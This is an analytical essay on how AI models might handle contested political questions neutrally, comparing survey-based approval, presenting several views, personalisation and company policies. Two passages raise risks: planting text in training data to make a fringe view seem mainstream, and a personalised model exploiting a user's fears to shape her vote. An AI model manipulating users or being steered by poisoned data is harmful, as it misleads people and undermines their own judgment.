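Stray explains why it would be a mistake for a developer to define neutrality by its results and adjust the model until talking to it doesn't change how people intend to vote. Suppose a supporter of party X doesn't know that its leaders have called for an end to elections, and would abandon the party if she found out. A model trained to have no effect on her vote would have to hide this from her or argue her out of her reaction. People sometimes have good reasons to change their minds, and this kind of training doesn't distinguish good reasons from bad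 ones.

Telling a model to stick to the facts doesn't solve the problem either, because someone still has to decide which facts about party X matter most. A model can mislead people with true statements by leaving out important facts, picking unusual examples or casting doubt on one side's sources.

Neutrality can also create false balance by treating a strong case and a weak one as equals. Suppose court records show that party X funds an armed group. An answer that says only that critics allege this and the party denies it would be unfair to the critics and misleading to everyone else. Sorensen and colleagues suggest telling users how well supported each view is, although they noted in 2024 that models weren't good at this. A model can avoid the worst of the problem by stating the funding as fact and staying neutral only on whether "fascist" is the right word for the party.

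Neutral answers may also make people more neutral. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, by the University of Chicago researcher Cristina Gârbacea, cites a 2026 study by Abdulhai and colleagues. When people used language models extensively, the number of essays that stayed neutral on contested questions rose by nearly 70 per cent. Gârbacea takes this as a sign that training on combined preferences suppresses differences of opinion. The writers may have kept their opinions and only picked up the models' cautious tone, but even that would matter to someone who values open disagreement.

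### A survey test for neutrality

Stray, of the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, proposes a definition of neutrality that a developer could test, called maximum equal approval. The developer surveys people on each side of a dispute and asks whether an answer fairly represents their view, among others. It then looks for the answer that the most people on each side approve, with the same percentage approving on every side. The idea comes from Wikipedia's policy on neutrality, which asks editors to write articles that all the main parties to a dispute would accept as accurate accounts of their views.

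The wording of the survey question matters. Raters normally choose the answer they like best, and there the sixty and the forty disagree completely. But one of the sixty can prefer answer 1 and still agree that a longer answer describes her reasons fairly. Suppose the surveys gave these results for party X:

| Draft | Approval among the sixty | Approval among the forty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An accusation, with one line on the party's denial | 85% | 10% |
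| "X does not fit either label" | 25% | 40% |
| Both cases in brief | 55% | 55% |
| Both cases in full | 75% | 65% |

The neutral verdict does badly here because it includes neither side's argument. An answer midway between two camps can therefore still fail to describe their disagreement fairly.

The last two rows show that the definition is ambiguous. If approval has to be exactly equal, the brief draft wins, even though both sides think the full draft represents them better. But Stray also describes the goal as the highest approval that all sides can reach at the same time. On that reading the full draft wins, because at least 65 per cent of each side approve of it. The second reading is more sensible. It amounts to the maximin rule applied to sides' approval instead of individuals' welfare.

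As under maximin, a side's size makes no difference, so a group of five would have as much influence as the sixty if it counted as a side. Stray sees this as an advantage for minorities. He bases the approach on the equal dignity of the people who hold opposing views, without claiming that the views are equally good. His argument is closer to one from rights than to one from votes or welfare, although the approach gives nobody a veto.

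To illustrate the idea, Stray asked a small language model whether the war in Gaza was a genocide and kept three of its replies. One leaned towards no, one towards yes, and one listed arguments for both. He expects the last to come closest to maximum equal approval, though only a survey could confirm it. He also warns that the maximum could be low, perhaps 20 per cent approval on each side, because people with strong opinions tend to see even careful reporting as biased against them.

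That tendency gives partisans a way to manipulate the test. If the forty call any answer that mentions the party's worst speeches unfair, their approval of the full draft will fall sharply, and a draft that leaves out the speeches could win. The sixty could reject that draft in response. Stray notes that if people value accuracy and completeness, the winning answer will probably be rigorous, since a side won't approve an answer that leaves out its best evidence. But people can still object to the other side's evidence, so a developer would have to check separately that the answer is true.

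### Which views count as reasonable

An answer that presents a range of views must still leave some out. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if "significant swaths" of the population would agree with it. A developer may add further restrictions, such as for safety. Both "fascist" and "not fascist" qualify, since sixty people hold one view and forty the other. A political scientist's view that the party is authoritarian but not fascist might qualify on the evidence, even if hardly anyone else has heard of it.

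An answer can therefore include a view that few people hold if evidence supports it. This helps purely moral views less, because there may be no evidence that could support them in the way a court record supports a claim about funding. If one per cent of people think that eating eggs is as bad as eating meat, they can offer arguments, but someone has to decide whether arguments count.

Their definition of a correct answer creates another risk for small groups. An answer counts as correct if somebody can conclusively verify it, or if an overwhelming majority of people "across various backgrounds" would agree with it. Suppose 95 of the hundred users think that a small religion's fasting rules are cruel to children, and the five members disagree. If the 95 are enough to make their view count as correct, a model could present it without mentioning any disagreement, even though nobody has verified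 it. The words "across various backgrounds" may protect the five, because their religion is a background too. But then any small group could stop a view from counting as correct by rejecting it, so the result depends on how finely the developer divides people into groups.

Stray would include positions that many people hold or that have serious consequences for many people. He thinks a survey could realistically cover only three to five groups per question, so the developer would still leave out most minorities most of the time. He also warns that an attacker could plant text in a model's training data to make a fringe position appear widespread, and the model would then present it as one of the main views.

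Whether a model should discuss a minority view can depend on context. It shouldn't bring up flat-earth arguments whenever somebody mentions the globe, but Stray thinks it should address them fairly when the user believes them, in the hope of making the case for a round earth more convincing. The same approach could help the religion's five members. The model could explain their reasons whenever someone asks about fasting, and leave fasting out of a general answer about raising children.

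### How much space each view gets

People who agree on which views to include can still disagree about how much space each should get. In its 2025 rules, OpenAI told its model to allocate attention in proportion to each view's "level of acceptance and evidential support". If acceptance alone decided, a 200-word answer about party X would give 120 words to the view held by 60% of people and 80 to the view held by the other 40%. A view held by one person in a hundred would get two words.

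Acceptance and evidence can also conflict. If most people believe a false report that party X has a secret army, the view is widely accepted but has no evidence behind it. The rule doesn't specify how to weigh the two, or whether acceptance is measured among users, citizens of the country concerned or the whole world. Giving each view equal space would avoid these calculations, but it could make a view with few believers and little evidence look like an equal side in the debate.

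Presenting a range of views reduces the conflict without removing it. The majority and the minority no longer disagree over a single verdict, but they can still disagree over length, order and wording. These disagreements are probably easier to settle, because someone may accept having her side presented second even if she could not accept an answer that partly supports an accusation she wants denied.

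Some tasks also require a single answer. Sorensen and colleagues point out that their approach needs long answers. If a newspaper asks a model to sort fifty parties into "far right" and "other", the model has to put each party in one of the two groups. It can note the disagreement, but the newspaper's chart will probably leave the note out. As companies and governments use models to filter and classify material, more of the contested judgments will take this form.

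A user can also insist on a one-word answer. OpenAI's 2025 rules gave the example of someone who claims he will be punished unless the model picks a side in a debate. In the approved reply, the model openly used a lottery, saying that it was flipping an imaginary coin and that the coin had landed on yes.

### Giving users the answers they want

Gârbacea argues for dropping the search for a shared answer wherever possible. If 60 per cent of raters like direct answers and 40 per cent like careful qualifications, training on their combined preferences produces a model that is too blunt for the second group. A model that learns each user's preference can serve both groups. Gârbacea calls this a Pareto improvement, meaning that some people gain and nobody loses.

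For matters of style, that seems right. Suppose an answer is worth 10 to each person in their preferred style and 1 in the other. Giving everyone direct answers produces 640, while fitting the style to the user produces 1,000, and the sixty are no worse off. Majority rule, aggregate welfare and individual rights would all support the change. The practical benefits could also be substantial. Personalised models did 15 to 30 per cent better than ordinary ones on LaMP, a standard test of personalised language tasks, although that doesn't show how well they would handle a contested political statement.

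The Party X case is different because people care about what others read. In an earlier version of the example, 8 of each person's 9 points concerned other people's answers and 1 concerned her own. Suppose those 8 points are proportional to the share of the other ninety-nine users who get the answer she favours. The table compares giving everyone answer 1 with giving each user her preferred verdict.

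| | Everyone gets answer 1 | Each user gets her preferred verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value to each of the sixty | 10 | 6.8 |
| Value to each of the forty | 1 | 5.2 |
| Total | 640 | 612 |

Personalisation now leaves each member of the majority 3.2 points worse off and lowers the total. It still helps the forty, so it has become another trade-off between the two groups.

A developer could restore the Pareto improvement by ignoring preferences about what other people read. The sixty would then be as well off as before, because they still get answer 1 themselves, and each of the forty would gain 1 point. So personalisation leaves the majority no worse off only if external preferences shouldn't count, as Dworkin holds, or if people, unlike the two users with separate assistants, have none.

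### When an answer affects someone else

Some people have a personal stake in what a model tells others, and a developer could not ignore that stake as an external preference. A party member could lose her job over the label, for example, and the people an answer describes may have a legitimate objection to it even if they never use the model.

Gârbacea accepts a limit of this kind and divides a model's behaviour into three categories:

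- Style, tone, length and technical level mainly affect the user, so the model can adapt them freely.
- Value-laden and sensitive subjects require safeguards. Users should know that the model is adapting and be able to correct or reset what it has learned about them.
- Factual accuracy, safety-critical information and content that harms third parties must stay the same for everyone, whatever users want.

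This is a sensible starting point, and it easily handles the case of a user who wants to hear that an invented scandal is true. But an answer about party X seems to belong in all three categories, because its tone is a matter of style, its verdict is value-laden, and it may affect party members or the people the party wants to expel. Gârbacea suggests setting the limits through open deliberation that people can contest, much as legal systems make rules for citizens with different values, but this again raises the question of whose preferences should count in the deliberation.

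Elections make the line harder to draw. If personalised answers make supporters of party X more committed, the resulting government will also affect people who never used the model. But any conversation about politics can affect others in this way, so ruling out personalisation on those grounds would also rule out a friend's advice on how to vote. A narrower limit would prohibit false statements, threats and material aimed at particular people, but still let users ask for arguments they already agree with.

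### Isolation and manipulation

A model that always agrees with its user may keep her from hearing other views. Gârbacea acknowledges that this could be worse than social media filter bubbles, because a language model interprets and summarises information as well as selecting it. If the sixty and the forty get all their news from models fitted to their opinions, they may come to disagree about what party X has done as well as what to call it. People may also stop revising their values if nothing challenges them.

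The proposed remedy is to require the model to show each user a certain range of views, while otherwise satisfying her preferences as far as it can. Many people say they don't want to live in a filter bubble, so the model could treat that wish as one of the preferences it serves. If a user does want a filter bubble, the model would have to go against her preferences for her own good or for everyone else's. In either case, the model would need a list of views worth showing, so someone would still have to decide which views are reasonable.

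Personalisation also makes manipulation easier. A model with data on which arguments and fears move a particular user could choose the ones most likely to change her vote. It could also shape her preferences over months and then appear to be doing only what she wants. Gârbacea replies that making everyone use a model designed for the majority is also manipulation, because it makes people more alike. But this uses the word too broadly, since a shared answer can be unfair to the forty without exploiting anything the developer knows about them. Journalists can also read and criticise a shared answer, whereas nobody else sees a message written for one user.

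It matters whether the user or the model starts the personalisation. A user who asks for the case against calling party X fascist knows she is getting one side, but if a model has inferred her politics from her job and her taste in jokes, she may think its answer is impartial. The inference could also be wrong. Sorensen and colleagues warn that steering a model towards a broadly defined group can reduce that group to a stereotype, and studies of raters have found that members of the same group often disagree. A religious woman who supports gay marriage could keep getting answers based on a stereotype of what religious women believe.

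Some adaptation happens without anyone choosing it. Stray cites work by Emillie de Keulenaar in which language models gave different answers in Armenian and Azerbaijani about which country Nagorno-Karabakh belongs to, a territory Armenia and Azerbaijan have fought over. Each answer might please most of the people who ask in that language, but nobody requested a tailored answer, and few users would think to check the answer in the other language. Stray thinks everyone should get the same answer to a question like this, but he doesn't claim to know what it should be.

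### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's written policy has combined all three designs. Under its 2025 rules, the model would generally answer a moral question, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, by describing laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. It would give the strongest arguments for each significant view. A user, or a developer building a product on the model, could override this default and ask for one side's case. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* calls this combination objectivity by default with strong user controls.

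These rules drew on votes and rights more than on welfare. They gave more attention to widely accepted views, which is a mild form of majority influence, and left conclusions to the user, which resembles respecting a right to form her own opinions. The clearest appeal to rights was an exception for fundamental human rights violations. By default, the model would state plainly that genocide and slavery are wrong, even if a majority disagreed. The rules didn't depend on who would gain or lose most from an answer.

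The exception requires a developer to decide which claims of right are beyond dispute. Hardly anyone defends slavery, but people on both sides of the abortion debate say that a fundamental right is at stake. If the developer chooses a claim that many users reject, Waldron's objection applies.

OpenAI's rules on customisation fit less well with concern for users' autonomy. In one example, a developer told the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and the model gave that view as its own. OpenAI noted that the user might not realise that anyone had changed the default, but said it generally allowed developers "broad latitude" to change it. It was stricter about ChatGPT, where other companies' customisation wasn't supposed to introduce biases that could stop users from forming informed opinions. But someone who uses the model on another company's website has just as much interest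 in knowing that it is arguing for one side.

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need to understand people's intentions and values to handle situations their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that a new subsection covers how conversations and stored memories should inform a model's understanding of what people want. This gives personalisation a larger place in the written policy.

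Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version of the spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He quotes a warning that a model which "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency. The model may raise information that a user has overlooked, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of her conclusion as her decision. So a model that remembers that a user supports party X could use this to understand her question, but it shouldn't assume that she wants only to hear the party defended. Giving priority to each person's own intentions is closer to the idea of a protected sphere than to a vote among raters.

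### Anthropic's constitution and outside checks

Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's approach, which relies on rules of action, with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which emphasises character and virtue. A character-based approach doesn't clearly belong with votes, welfare or rights, since a fair-minded person would probably consider all three. It may handle unforeseen disputes better than rules would. But an outsider can more easily show that a model broke a rule against giving its own opinion than that it failed to be fair-minded.

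*SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models from six companies to check whether they follow either kind of document. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, averaging 84 per cent on Claude's constitution. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 79 per cent, and scored lower on avoiding political manipulation. OpenAI's models did better than others at presenting varied political opinions and avoiding judgmental refusals. Newer models have replaced those audited, so the scores are weak evidence of current behaviour. They also measure only how well a model follows its company's own policy, which could itself be unfair.

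### OpenAI's bias measurements

In October 2025, OpenAI published a study of political bias in its models. *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, a press article about the study, lists behaviours that OpenAI counted as bias. These include presenting political opinions as the model's own, amplifying a user's emotional language and covering only one side of a contested topic. One test question asked why the government was funding "racist border militarization" while children died seeking asylum. OpenAI wanted a reply that covered different viewpoints without adopting the user's framing.

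According to the same article, OpenAI's GPT-5 models showed about 30 per cent less bias than earlier ones, and fewer than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's replies to real users showed signs of it. The second figure is less reassuring because most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If one reply in a hundred were political, 0.01 per cent of all replies would be one per cent of the political ones. The article also criticises OpenAI for never defining bias and for not making clear who had written the test questions.

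Tests like these measure how a model talks about party X more than whether it treats the sixty and the forty fairly. A model that always calmly replied "X does not fit either label" might score well, even if the evidence strongly favoured one side. Adding Stray's survey question would show whether people on each side recognised their own views in the answers.

People can support neutrality in principle but disagree about how to apply it. In OpenAI's 2025 comparison of its rules with the public's rankings, agreement on objectivity and fairness was high despite disputes over political content. People may like the idea of an objective model partly because they expect it to agree with them.

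### Neutrality as a condition of government contracts

In July 2025, a US executive order on ideological neutrality barred "woke" AI from federal contracts. A government has a reasonable interest in what its own software tells people. If a citizen asks a public agency's model about her benefits, she shouldn't have to hear opinions about a political party. The liberal argument for neutrality is strongest here, because the state has more power over her than any company does and she often can't go elsewhere.

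But the same argument is a reason to be wary of letting a government define neutrality. "Woke" is a contested label, much like "fascist", and people mostly apply it to one side's views. An official who uses it to decide which models an agency may buy is taking a position in a dispute that neutrality was supposed to keep the state out of. Defending the order as majority rule, because an elected president issued it, would equally allow the next president to bar models for the opposite bias. Neither order would protect people who always lose elections.

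The condition could also affect people outside government. If a developer trains one model for all its customers, changing it to win a federal contract alters the answers everyone gets, including users in other countries who had no vote. Stray's definition would be a better basis for a contract than a list of forbidden ideas, because an agency could survey people from several parties and publish the results. The developer could also build a separate version for the government. Other users would then keep their answers, but a civil servant and a citizen who asked about party X might get different ones.
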